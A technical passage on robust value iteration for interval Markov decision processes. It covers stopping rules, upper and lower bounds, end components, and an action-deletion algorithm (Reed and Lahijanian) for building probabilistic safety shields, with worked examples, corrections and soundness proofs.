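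The limit of V_k is also the least fixed point of T with values between 0 and 1 that equals 1 on the unsafe states. If W is another such fixed point, then V₀ ≤ W, so V_k ≤ TᵏW = W for every k, and the limit is at most W. Wu and Koutsoukos identify the same limit in their convergence proof.

V_∞ bounds the probability of an unsafe outcome even for policies that randomise and use the whole history. Suppose that with k steps left in any state s′, this probability is at most V_k(s′) for every policy, adversary and history. With k + 1 steps left in state s, it is then at most an average of terms of the form Σ P(s′)V_k(s′), even if the policy randomises over actions and the adversary consults the history. The largest possible term is V_{k+1}(s), so the average cannot exceed it. By induction, V_k bounds the probability of an unsafe outcome within k steps for every policy, and an opponent who picks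 the maximising choice at each step attains this bound. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is the limit of these probabilities as k grows, so it cannot exceed V_∞.

A stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can do just as much damage over an unlimited horizon. The adversary only needs the corners of each uncertainty set, because an expected value is a linear function of the distribution and is therefore largest at a corner. Intervals and L1 balls have finitely many corners, so there are only finitely many stationary pairs of policy and adversary. Now introduce a discount γ slightly below 1, and let an opponent who reaches an unsafe state at step τ collect γ^τ, or nothing if that never happens. With a discount, T has exactly one fixed point, and a stationary pair that picks the maximising choices attains it. Let γ approach 1. Since there are only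 finitely many stationary pairs, at least one of them, σ, is optimal for a sequence of discounts that tends to 1. For any other pair ρ, however complicated, and any discount in that sequence,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\gamma^{\tau}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\sigma[\gamma^{\tau}]\ \le\ \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\text{reach an unsafe state}).$$

As γ tends to 1, the left side tends to the probability that ρ reaches an unsafe state. So no pair has a higher probability of reaching an unsafe state than σ.

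An untrusted controller with a long memory is therefore no more dangerous than the worst fixed rule within the same allowed actions. The adversary in the recursion may choose a new probability of a fall at every visit, whereas a real floor has one fixed probability for each action. The result also shows that this extra freedom does not increase the computed risk over an unlimited horizon.

Sets with curved boundaries can break the argument. In an example from Meggendorfer and colleagues, a system reaches one end state with probability p, reaches another with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose the first end state is unsafe and the adversary chooses p. For p > 0, the risk is p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. But at p = 0 the system never moves and the risk is 0, so no choice of p maximizes the risk.

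### Stopping too early understates the risk

None of this determines how many sweeps to run. The usual rule, which Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm also uses, is to stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance. This rule can stop the iteration while the values are still far from correct.

Suppose that at each step a system stays in its current state with probability 0.999, fails with probability 0.0006 and ends safely with probability 0.0004. It will eventually leave the state, and the probability that it fails is 0.0006/0.001 = 0.6. The first sweep of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0006. With a tolerance of 0.001, the calculation stops there and returns an estimate a thousand times too small, so the state would pass a threshold of 10%, or even 0.1%.

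After k sweeps, the value in this example is 0.6 × (1 − 0.999ᵏ). The remaining error is always 999 times the last change, so a tolerance of one in a million would still leave an error of about 0.001, after some 6,400 sweeps. If the change is instead measured relative to the current value, a tolerance of 0.001 stops the calculation after about 700 sweeps at a value of 0.30, half the true risk. In discounted problems, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change, so one can choose a safe tolerance in advance. Reachability problems have no discount, so this bound does not apply and the ratio depends on the model.

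Haddad and Monmege found the same failure in PRISM, a widely used program for computing such probabilities. Their example has 21 states in a row. From the middle state, the system moves left or right with equal probability. After that, each move either continues outwards or returns to the middle, again with equal probability. By symmetry, the chance of ending at the left end is 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 sweeps and reported 0.000977. With the relative rule, it stopped after 780 sweeps and reported 0.198. It gave no warning in either case.

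Value iteration from below underestimates the probability of reaching the target if it stops early. The estimate is cautious when the target is a goal that a robot should reach, but optimistic when the target is an unsafe state. Stopping early never removes an action wrongly, because an action whose Q-value has already reached p from below violates the threshold, but it can keep actions that should be removed.

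### Adding bounds from above

The remedy is to run a second sequence that starts too high. Let U₀ be 0 in states from which no choice of actions and distributions can lead to an unsafe state, and 1 everywhere else. Applying the same sweep T lowers the values, but never below V_∞, so the true value always lies between V_k and U_k. The gap U_k − V_k bounds the error, so the calculation can stop once it is small at every state. Haddad and Monmege call this interval iteration, where the intervals are bounds on V, not on transition probabilities. On the row of 21 states, their program needed 10,548 sweeps and returned a value between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

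For the state that stays put with probability 0.999, U_k is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.999ᵏ, so the gap is 0.999ᵏ and falls below 0.001 after 6,905 sweeps. Checking a state against a limit p can take far fewer sweeps. If p is 10%, the lower value for this state exceeds it after 183 sweeps, which shows that the state is unsafe. Showing that a state is safe requires an upper value below p.

One can also guess an upper bound and check it. Let U be any nonnegative values that equal 1 on unsafe states, and suppose one sweep raises none of them, so TU ≤ U. Then V₀ ≤ U, so V_k ≤ TᵏU ≤ U for all k, and U is a valid upper bound. In the example above, one sweep turns a guess of 0.601 into 0.600999, which passes, and a guess of 0.5 into 0.5001, which fails. One sweep is enough to check another program's values this way, whatever stopping rule that program used.

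Meggendorfer and colleagues use optimistic value iteration, which guesses upper bounds from the current lower bounds and then verifies them. They chose it because it runs faster in practice than iterating down from an upper bound fixed in advance. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a method for ordinary MDPs that guesses a state's value and tests whether the guess is too high or too low. The result tightens either the upper or the lower bound.

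### Loops that block the upper bounds

Iteration from above fails when the system can stay in one part of the state space forever. Suppose a parked robot can either wait, which changes nothing, or leave, which carries a 30% risk of an unsafe outcome. The worst-case value is 0.3. But the upper value starts at 1, and waiting leads back to the same state, so the maximum over the two actions is 1 in every sweep. Every number from 0.3 to 1 is a fixed point here. The sequence from above stays at the largest, while the sequence from below converges to the least, as the proof requires. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a similar case, in which the upper bound stays at 1 while the true value is 1/2.

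Such a loop is called an end component. It is a set of states, with some choices in each, that lets the system move between all of the states forever with no chance of leaving. All the states in an end component have the same worst-case value, because the opponent can get from any of them to any other with certainty and then take the worst exit. So we can merge them into a single state, delete the choices that stay inside and keep the exits. If there are no exits and no unsafe state inside, the value is 0. After the merge, the parked robot can only leave, and its upper value falls to 0.3 in one sweep. Once all end components are merged, T has only one fixed point, and the sequences from above and below both converge to it.

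Interval MDPs add a complication when a lower bound is zero, because the adversary can then switch a transition off. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if this never happens, and unstable otherwise. Suppose the parked robot can only wait on a slope, where it slides to an edge with probability between 0 and 0.1 per step, and the edge has a value of 0.3. The true worst case is 0.3, because the robot will eventually slide if the adversary keeps the probability at 0.1. But when value iteration starts from an upper value of 1, the adversary does best by setting the probability of sliding to 0, so the upper value stays at 1.

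Haddad and Monmege solve this in polynomial time. To find the components, they start with all the states and drop every action whose bounds force some probability out of the current set. They then split the set into parts whose states can all reach one another, and repeat. They replace each action that can either stay inside a component or leave it with several actions, one for each outside destination. Each new action must give its destination a probability of at least 1 divided by the common denominator of all the action's bounds. Every corner that gives the destination a positive probability gives it at least this much, so the change removes none of these corners. On the slope the denominator is 10, so the robot must now slide with probability 0.1, and the upper value gets within 0.001 of 0.3 after 63 sweeps.

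The choice of denominator affects how many sweeps are needed. If the upper bound on sliding were 0.123457, the denominator would be a million, the adversary could let the robot slide with probability 0.000001 per step, and the same accuracy would take about 6.5 million sweeps. Rounding the bound up to 0.13 cuts this to about 650. The wider interval still contains the true probability, and the computed risk in this case stays the same. Haddad and Monmege show that finding the exact smallest probability, instead of using the common denominator, is NP-complete.

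Loops are harder to handle in ordinary robust planning. Meggendorfer and colleagues explain that the adversary may then trap the agent in part of a component, so the component's states can have different values. Their merging method therefore assumes constant support, meaning that every distribution in an uncertainty set gives positive probability to the same next states. Gracia and colleagues avoid merging because they regard it as exponential for general robust MDPs. They prove that iteration from below converges to the right limit without merging, but this gives no stopping rule. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) provides the first sound rule for games in which both sides choose simultaneously, and leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

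### How many sweeps it takes

Haddad and Monmege also bound the speed of convergence after merging. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be a number of steps, never larger than the number of states, within which the system has a positive chance of reaching an end state whatever the choices. After nI sweeps, the gap between the two sequences is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. This bound can stay close to 1 for a very long time. In the row of states, the required number of sweeps roughly doubles with every state added on each side of the middle. The row of 21 states needed 10,548 sweeps, so a row of 41 would need about 11 million.

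Wu and Koutsoukos claimed that the number of sweeps grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The row of states is a counterexample, and Meggendorfer and colleagues state that the number can be exponential, although far fewer sweeps usually suffice. Reed and Lahijanian state that value iteration takes |X|²|U| operations for |X| states and |U| actions, but that counts only one sweep.

A finite horizon avoids all of these problems. If the rule covers H steps, H sweeps give the exact answer, V_H, even if there are loops, and no stopping rule is needed. The state that stays put with probability 0.999 has a worst-case value of 5.7% over 100 steps, and it meets a 10% limit for up to 182 steps. Reed and Lahijanian's satellite rule covers only two steps, so a few sweeps are enough. Their rules for the two-dimensional system apply for all time, so the tolerance matters there.

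A finite-horizon answer holds only for that horizon, and a long horizon takes many sweeps. A machine that acts once a minute for a year needs 525,600. The worst policy and the worst distributions may also depend on how many steps are left. With three steps left, an adversary may prefer a quick gamble, while with a thousand it may prefer a slow route to certain failure. The computed value can therefore be somewhat higher than any single fixed model would produce.

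### Solving the problem exactly

Linear programming can replace the sweeps. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, treat probability as a fluid. They inject one unit at the starting state and track x_s, the expected number of visits to state s, and f_{s,s′}, the expected number of moves from s to s′. The visits to a state must equal the flow into it (plus the injected unit at the start), and the flow out of it must equal the visits. The proportions f_{s,s′}/x_s must form a distribution that the uncertainty set allows. That condition involves a division, but multiplying it by x_s makes it linear. For intervals it becomes

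$$\check P(s,s')\,x_s\ \le\ f_{s,s'}\ \le\ \hat P(s,s')\,x_s .$$

The worst-case risk is the largest possible flow into the unsafe states. In the example with a 0.999 chance of staying put, the expected number of visits x satisfies x = 1 + 0.999x, so x = 1,000. Each visit has a 0.0006 chance of leading to an unsafe state, so the risk is 0.0006 × 1,000 = 0.6, which we can calculate without iteration.

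This linear program covers models with one action per state, which Asadi and colleagues call robust Markov chains. The problem of this section fits that description once A is fixed, because the controller and the adversary act together and each allowed action gets its own share of the flow. An exact answer can therefore be computed in polynomial time when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. L1 balls qualify, since a few auxiliary variables reduce their exponentially many inequalities to a number proportional to the number of states. For ordinary robust planning, Asadi and colleagues solve the linear program repeatedly while they improve the agent's policy. On two benchmarks where the number of possible next states grows with the model, their method scaled much better than one that builds the whole game explicitly. It was slower on a third, a frozen-lake grid, where each action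 has only a few possible next states.

Bahmani and colleagues implemented both kinds of method for interval MDPs. They report that their value iteration is slightly imprecise because of how it computes upper bounds, and that their exact alternative takes slightly more computation.

### Existing solvers

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) lists PRISM and Storm as model checkers that implement robust value iteration for interval MDPs. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) present IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package that runs the sweeps on many processor cores or on a graphics card. The method is well suited to this because each state's update is independent of the others. They report that the package substantially outperformed existing tools in time and memory. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, however, PRISM's solver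 for interval MDPs and IntervalMDP.jl both use stopping rules without a guarantee.

The program by Meggendorfer and colleagues computes bounds from both sides, to a precision of one in a million, and accepts intervals, general linear constraints and balls in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. They compared it with PRISM on four models with interval uncertainty:

| Model | States | Solving time with guarantee | Solving time in PRISM |
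|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

In these tests, the guarantee at most roughly doubles the running time, and in two of them it adds nothing. The tests compute an expected total reward rather than a violation probability, but the sweeps have the same form. IntervalMDP.jl ran out of memory while loading each of the four models. Meggendorfer and colleagues suspect this is because it lists all transitions explicitly, and they draw no conclusion about its speed.

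They also compared their program with one that lists the corners of each uncertainty set, this time for long-run average rewards. On one version of a 15 × 15 frozen-lake grid, their program took 2 seconds and the other had not finished after 15 minutes. Part of that gap may arise because one program is written in Java and the other in Python. With L1 and L2 balls as uncertainty sets, their program solved models with more than a million states in under a minute.

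Anyone using such a tool for this procedure must set both optimization directions correctly. Solvers for robust MDPs usually assume that the environment works against the agent. For the worst-case value, both must instead maximize the probability of reaching the unsafe states. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that their methods also apply when the environment helps the agent. With the usual setting, the solver would return the risk under the worst policy but the safest model the bounds allow, which is too low.

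## Removing unsafe actions until nothing changes

Value iteration finds the worst-case risk V for one fixed set of allowed actions. To find a set whose risk stays below p, Reed and Lahijanian (American Control Conference, July 2025) delete actions while value iteration is still running. In their Algorithm 1, shown below, A_k denotes the allowed-action sets, V_k the values, and Q_k(s,a) the Q-value computed from V_k.

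```
 1  A_0(s) ← all actions, for every state s
 2  V_0(s) ← 0, for every state s
 3  V_0(s) ← 1, for every unsafe state s
 4  k ← 0
 5  converged ← no
 6  while not converged:
 7      A_{k+1}(s) ← the actions in A_k(s) with Q_k(s,a) < p
 8      if A_{k+1}(s) is empty:
 9          A_{k+1}(s) ← the action in A_k(s) with the smallest Q_k(s,a)
10      if A_{k+1} differs from A_k in any state:
11          V_{k+1} ← V_0
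12      else:
13          V_{k+1}(s) ← the largest Q_k(s,a) among the actions in A_{k+1}(s)
14          if |V_{k+1}(s) − V_k(s)| < ε in every state:
15              converged ← yes
16      k ← k + 1
17  return V_k and A_k
```

Each pass through the loop begins with the test in line 7, which an action survives only if its Q-value is strictly below p.

The test runs in every pass, even before the values converge. This is valid because the values start at zero and rise. After j updates, V is the worst-case risk over j steps, so a Q-value computed from it is the worst-case risk over j + 1 steps. If an action's risk over that horizon is p, its risk over any longer horizon is at least p, as long as the allowed-action sets stay the same.

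Lines 8 and 9 supply the fallback action when every action in a state fails. This always happens in unsafe states, because the automaton stays violated once it registers a violation, so every action there has a Q-value of 1. Line 9 therefore cuts each unsafe state down to one action in the first pass. These cuts change no values, but line 10 counts them as changes.

If any state has lost an action, the algorithm restarts value iteration from V_0 (line 11). Otherwise it does an ordinary sweep (line 13) and stops once no value changes by ε or more (line 14).

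The returned values give the safe set. For a machine that starts in region q, the value of (q, z₀) must be below p, where z₀ is the automaton's starting state. Because line 14 can stop value iteration too early, a careful user checks the returned values against upper bounds on the true values before trusting them.

### A run by hand

An invented example has four states. Two are terminal, one harmful and one safe, and each has a single action that leaves the state unchanged. The threshold p is 0.1.

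| State | Action | Harm | State 2 | Safe end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | 0–0.02 | 0.9–1 | 0–0.1 |
| 1 | wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | careful | 0–0.05 | 0 | 0.95–1 |
| 2 | risky | 0.05–0.2 | 0 | 0.8–0.95 |

The algorithm stops after four passes:

| Pass | V(1), V(2) at the start | go | wait | careful | risky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | deletes risky, resets the values |
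| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | – | values become 0.02 and 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.05 | – | values become 0.069 and 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.069, 0.05 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.05 | – | nothing changes, so the run ends |

In the third pass, the adversary assigns harm its maximum probability of 0.02 and state 2 the remaining 0.98, so "go" scores 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. Both final values are below 0.1, so both states belong to the safe set. The controller may go or wait in state 1 but must be careful in state 2.

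Which actions remain depends on when they are tested. With "risky" still allowed, "go" would score 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216. If testing began only after the values settled, both actions would be above the threshold and be deleted, leaving only "wait" in state 1. Algorithm 1 deletes "risky" in the first pass, before the harm beyond state 2 affects the score of "go", so "go" remains. Early testing doesn't always prevent such an action from being deleted, which bears on the claim that the final set is the largest possible.

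### Why the values go back to the start

The reset changed nothing in the hand-worked run because the action was deleted in the first pass, when the values were still at V_0. The reset matters when an action fails in a later pass.

Suppose a parked robot can either idle, which keeps it parked, or leave. Leaving causes harm with probability 0.09 and otherwise leads to a state with a further risk of 0.05. In the first pass, "leave" scores 0.09 and the algorithm keeps it, so the parked state gets the value 0.09. In the second pass, "leave" scores 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, about 0.136, and the algorithm deletes it. The robot can now only idle, so its risk is zero.

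Without the reset, the parked state would keep the value 0.09 forever, because the Q-value of idling is the value of the parked state itself. This is the problem of several fixed points from the previous section. The leftover value would also spread to earlier states. If the only way forward from a state two moves upstream carries a 2% risk of its own and then leads to the parked state, the algorithm would score that action 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.09, about 0.108, and delete it, although its real risk is 0.02.

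Skipping the reset would make the procedure delete actions because of dangers that no longer exist. The final values would still not be too low, since iteration from any starting values at or above V_0 ends at or above the true ones. With the reset, the procedure deletes an action only when some policy within the current sets and some adversary together reach harm with probability p or more.

A deletion can also make another state safe again. If the hand-worked model has no "wait" action and has the robot's "leave" action in place of "risky", state 2 has the value 0.09 after the first pass, so in the second pass "go" scores about 0.108 and fails. Line 9 keeps "go" because it is the only action in state 1. The same pass deletes "leave", the values are reset, and state 1 ends at 0.069, inside the safe set. The safe set therefore has to come from the final values, because a program that marked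 states as lost as soon as they failed would wrongly exclude state 1.

### How many restarts there can be

The algorithm always stops. Lines 7 and 9 choose only from actions that are still allowed, so the sets never grow, and a restart happens only when at least one state-action pair has gone. Line 9 leaves at least one action in every state. With |X| states and |U| actions, the procedure starts with |X||U| pairs and never goes below |X|, so there are at most

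$$|X|\,(|U|-1)$$

restarts. After the last of them the sets are fixed, the values rise and cannot exceed 1, and so their changes eventually fall below any positive ε.

Some models come very close to this limit. One example is a chain of 100 states in which each state leads with certainty to the next and the last leads to harm. Every state has two actions that do the same thing. In the first pass, the state beside the harm fails on both actions, and the algorithm removes one of them. The values start again, and the state before it fails in the second pass of the new run. Each run removes an action one state further from the harm, so the values restart 100 times, after a total of 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 passes.

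Reed and Lahijanian give a different bound on the running time, O(|X|²·|U|!). They assume that value iteration takes |X|²|U| operations, and argue that in the worst case the algorithm removes one action per run until only one is left, which turns |U| into |U|!. But the runs happen one after another, so their costs should be added rather than multiplied. With 35 actions, the sum 35 + 34 + … + 1 is 630, while the product 35! is about 10⁴⁰.

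The bound is also too low in the number of states, because the algorithm may delete an action in one state at a time. In the corridor |U|! is 2, so the published formula grows with the square of the corridor's length. The number of passes already grows with the square, and each pass must handle every state, so the work grows at least with the cube. If K is the largest number of passes in any run, the restart count gives a corrected bound of

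$$O\big(K\,|X|^3\,|U|^2\big).$$

Reed and Lahijanian expect real problems to stay far from the worst case because there are usually many fewer actions than states. For rules with a short time limit, there is a stronger reason. Deleting actions cannot raise the risk over any number of steps. If a run makes its deletion in pass j, every surviving action with an alternative has passed the test in passes 1 to j and will pass it again in those passes of the next run. The next deletion must therefore come in pass j + 1 or later. (This assumes that line 9 keeps a single action when several tie.) If the rule can be broken only within the first H transitions, the Q-values stop changing after pass H, so the algorithm restarts at most H times, whatever the size of the model.

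Reed and Lahijanian's satellite rule covers two steps, and their automaton registers a violation one step late, so H is 3. The general limit is more than 1.7 million restarts, even before multiplying the model's 51,450 states by the automaton's. For this rule the limit is three, which helps explain why the calculation took less than five minutes.

A similar bound on the number of rounds appears in ordinary discounted planning. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) describes a version of policy iteration in which each round evaluates a policy, improves it, and deletes actions that cannot be optimal. It needs at most T·|S|(|A|−1) rounds for |S| states and |A| actions, where T depends only on |S| and the discount. These deletions leave the answer unchanged, so the method can carry its values forward. Algorithm 1 must restart its values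 because it deletes actions that the worst-case policy would use, which changes the problem.

### How many sweeps each run takes

The published bound can't limit the number of sweeps because it contains neither the tolerance ε nor any transition probability, and no limit exists in terms of states and actions alone. With the stopping test in line 14, a run has at most |X|/ε sweeps that fail the test. Each such sweep raises the value of at least one state by ε or more, values never fall within a run, and no value can rise by more than 1 in total.

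Value iteration can use up much of that allowance even on a tiny model. Suppose that from some state the system fails with probability 0.0000027 at each step and otherwise stays there. With a tolerance of one in a million, value iteration takes about 368,000 sweeps to stop.

The number of iterations needed to guarantee a given accuracy depends on the transition probabilities. *Sound Value Iteration* describes a small MDP on which PRISM and Storm each needed roughly 300,000 iterations, even with bounds from both sides. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that a limit on the number of steps is known in advance, and that it is tight but exponential.

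The figures for exact answers are hopeless. Haddad and Monmege show that, once end components have been merged, value iteration determines the exact probabilities in an ordinary MDP after at most

$$8N^3\left\lceil (1/\eta)^N \log_2 d\right\rceil$$

steps, where N is the number of states, η the smallest positive transition probability and d the largest denominator among the probabilities. For ten states with all probabilities in multiples of 0.05, that is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷.

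Replacing the open-ended runs with the linear program from the previous section would make the procedure run in polynomial time. Puggelli, Li and colleagues give polynomial-time checks for convex uncertainty sets in general in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*. Ordinary robust planning looks harder, because Pérez shows that a polynomial-time method for its threshold question would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved that fast was a long-standing open question when the paper appeared.

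An implementation could therefore limit each run to |X| sweeps, testing the actions in each sweep as before, and then compute the values exactly with a linear program. If an action fails the exact test, the implementation deletes it and starts a new run; otherwise it stops. It needs at most |X|(|U|−1) + 1 runs, each taking polynomial time. The early tests still protect actions such as "go" in the hand-worked model, and the exact test avoids the error from stopping too early.

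### The stopping test belongs inside the "else"

In Reed and Lahijanian's typeset listing, the stopping test in line 14 sits inside the "else" branch, next to the sweep in line 13, so the algorithm correctly skips it after a restart. Copying the listing as plain text can lose the "else" and the indentation, and a programmer may then run the test in every pass.

The flat version fails in the first pass. If that pass deletes anything, line 11 sets V_1 to V_0. The test then compares V_1 with V_0, which are equal, so the run ends.

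On the hand-worked model, the flat version returns after one pass with a value of 0 for both states, where the correct values are 0.069 and 0.05. The allowed actions are right only because no further deletion was due. The result would be much worse on Reed and Lahijanian's own models, where all actions are available in all states, including the unsafe ones. Line 9 therefore trims the actions of the unsafe states in the first pass. If it keeps a single action in each, the flat version always stops after that pass, having removed only the actions that are dangerous within a single step. It returns V_0, in which every state outside the unsafe ones has a risk of zero, and so classifies them all as safe.

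The fix is to run the test only after a sweep. A program that returns only zeros and ones probably has this fault, and the four-pass example is a quick way to check.

### The fallback is not always the safest action

The error in line 9 is in the paper itself. Reed and Lahijanian write that each state keeps "its safest action" if none meets the threshold, but line 9 chooses only among the actions that are still allowed, and the safest one may already have been removed.

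Suppose a state has two actions and p is 0.1. "Jump" causes harm with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends safely. "Walk" always leads to a second state, where every action causes harm with probability 0.6. In the first pass, "jump" scores 0.3, which is above p, while "walk" scores 0 because the second state's value is still 0, so the algorithm deletes "jump". After the restart, the second state's value rises to 0.6, and in the next pass "walk" scores 0.6. This is also above p, but line 9 keeps "walk" because it is the only action left, so the controller faces a 60% risk of harm instead of the 30% risk from "jump".

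The state is outside the safe set either way, and the bound for states inside the safe set still holds because the final values account for the bad fallback. But the inflated value can make actions that lead to this state fail unnecessarily. An otherwise harmless action that reaches it with probability 0.2 scores 0.12 and fails, but would score 0.06 and pass with "jump" as the fallback.

Letting line 9 choose among all the original actions would fix this example, but not every case, because the Q-values it compares come from an unfinished run. Suppose "walk" instead causes harm at once with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads to a state with a risk of 0.5. Its true risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In the first pass, before any action has been deleted, "walk" scores 0.2 and "jump" scores 0.3. Both fail, and line 9 wrongly keeps "walk".

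Other shields avoid both problems by judging the fallback against all actions and by the lowest risk that later behaviour can achieve:

- *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the safest available action when no action is safe enough, so that the controller never gets stuck.
- Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose probability of staying safe is within a margin κ of the best. With κ = 0.05, actions with risks of 0.30 and 0.33 would both stay available and one with 0.60 would not. The controller then keeps some choice even in a state that fails the threshold.
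- Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, work with controllers that randomise. When their shield blocks a choice, it restricts the controller to the actions that preserve the minimum achievable risk and keeps the controller's own proportions among them. If the controller gave those actions no probability at all, the shield picks evenly among them.

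The same idea fixes Algorithm 1. Before its loop starts, the corrected algorithm computes the ordinary robust plan, which minimises the risk under the worst adversary over all actions. When every action in a state fails, line 9 permanently assigns that plan's action to the state. In both versions of the example, that action is "jump", with a risk of 0.3.

This adds little computation, because the robust plan requires only one extra calculation. An action may now return after its deletion, but only once in each state, so a state's set can change at most |U| times and there are at most |X||U| restarts. The guarantee for the safe set does not depend on the choice made in line 9, because the last run evaluates the sets that remain.

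The installed action may still not be the best one, because the robust plan assumes careful behaviour afterwards, while the real controller may use any allowed action. This adds less than p to the planned risk. Outside the safe set the controller must follow the plan, so the chance of harm before it enters the safe set is at most the planned risk. Once inside, its remaining risk is below p. When p is 0.1, a state with a planned risk of 0.3 therefore has a true worst-case risk below 0.4.

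## What the final set guarantees

The procedure gives each state s a set of allowed actions and a value V(s). A controller that starts in s and takes only allowed actions reaches an unsafe state with probability at most V(s), whichever distributions the adversary picks from the uncertainty sets. From any state in the safe set, that probability is below p. These bounds require V to be the exact worst-case value or an upper bound on it, because value iteration that stops too early returns values that are too low.

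### The proof

The earlier argument that value iteration finds the worst case contains this proof in outline. Writing it out shows which assumption each step uses.

Let h be the history so far, ending in state s. Write π(a | h) for the probability that the controller picks action a, and P_h(s′ | a) for the probability that the system then moves to s′. Both may depend on the whole history. Let w_k(h) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next k steps. We claim that w_k(h) ≤ V_k(s) for every k and h.

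For k = 0, both sides are 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the claim holds for k. If s is unsafe, both sides are 1 for k + 1 as well. Otherwise,

$$\begin{aligned}
w_{k+1}(h) &= \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid a)\,w_k(h,a,s')\\
&\le \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid a)\,V_k(s')\\
&\le \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_k(s')\\
&\le \max_{a\in A(s)}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_k(s')\ =\ V_{k+1}(s).
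\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality applies the claim for k steps to the longer history. The second requires the system's actual next-state distribution to lie in the uncertainty set for s and a, regardless of the history. The third requires the controller to stay within A(s), since an average of values over allowed actions can't exceed the largest of those values. For an unlimited horizon, w_k(h) tends to the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state as k grows, and V_k(s) never exceeds V(s).

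Baheri and Wei prove the same bound for tasks with a step limit, where the controller is a language model that reads its entire transcript before each action. The proof also covers a neural network that updates its weights after every trial and a controller that someone replaces halfway through a run, because in both cases the behaviour at any moment depends only on the past and on chance.

### Certifying a set from any source

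Reed and Lahijanian prove their guarantee by arguing that if an unsafe policy exists, then an unsafe stationary policy exists too, and that the algorithm deletes every unsafe stationary policy. The induction above instead uses only the final allowed-action set and the values computed for it, so the guarantee holds however the algorithm chose the set, provided the last evaluation is sound.

The same evaluation can therefore certify a set that an engineer wrote by hand or a neural network produced. It is enough to guess upper values U and check, as before, that one sweep raises none of them. In the hand-worked model, with "go", "wait" and "careful" allowed, suppose U is 0.07 for state 1 and 0.05 for state 2. A sweep gives 0.069 and 0.05, so U passes, and both states meet the 10% threshold. If the set also allowed "risky", the sweep would give 0.2 for state 2, and U would fail.

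The sweep must use the worst allowed action in each state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also check upper values with one sweep, but theirs uses the best action because their shield tracks a risk budget while the system runs. With "risky" allowed, a best-action sweep would give 0 for state 1 and 0.05 for state 2, so U would pass the check. But a controller that goes and then takes the risky action can cause harm with probability 0.216.

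A single confidence statement about all the transition probabilities also covers a set chosen with the same data, but other confidence statements are narrower. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states that a system can stay inside with high probability. Their confidence bound covers a calculation for one set fixed in advance. A search that repeats the calculation for many sets and keeps the best tends to keep one whose estimate was too favourable. If each of 20 sets had an independent 5% chance of a wrong estimate, the chance of at least one error would be about 64%. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call the result of their search a candidate until a separate argument certifies it.

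### From the model to the real system

On a real machine, the guarantee depends on conditions that the calculation can't check.

The guarantee requires the true transition probabilities to lie in the uncertainty sets. A single move to a next state that the model rules out shows that they don't. Smaller errors appear only in counts over repeated trials. Suppose the stored interval for the probability of a fall on a stride is 0.02 to 0.19, and fresh trials produce 20 falls in 50. The new 95% interval is about 0.26 to 0.55, which doesn't overlap the stored one, so at least one of them is wrong. Baheri and Wei add that the probabilities must not depend on which controller acts. A file system treats a delete command the same way whoever sends it, but a person or a rival program may react differently to different controllers.

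The filter also needs the true state. If a sensor fails to register that the robot has entered the wet area, the filter will let a wet robot drive onto the charger. Such errors can show up as recorded jumps between states that are impossible under the model, or as disagreement with a second sensor. If the sensor narrows the state down to a few possibilities, the filter can permit only the actions allowed in all of them. This preserves the guarantee, but there may be no such action.

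For continuous systems, Reed and Lahijanian transfer their guarantee only to policies that choose the same action everywhere in a region. A neural network that takes the exact position as input won't do that. The induction shows that this restriction is unnecessary if the intervals cover the transition probabilities from every point of the region, because the exact position can then be part of the history h.

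The guarantee also requires the uncertainty set for s and a to contain the next-state distribution after every history. A set built from logs describes an average over the logged histories, so it is sure to contain the distribution for each history only if the state is Markov, meaning that the current state and action alone determine the distribution of the next state.

If the state is only nearly Markov, the remedy from Baheri and Wei described earlier is to widen every L1 ball by the deviation η, which raises the computed risk by at most η/2 per step. Later sweeps average these increases without enlarging them, so the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over a horizon of T steps. For a machine that acts once a minute for a day, keeping this increase below one percentage point requires η below about 0.000014. The formula gives no useful limit over an unlimited horizon.

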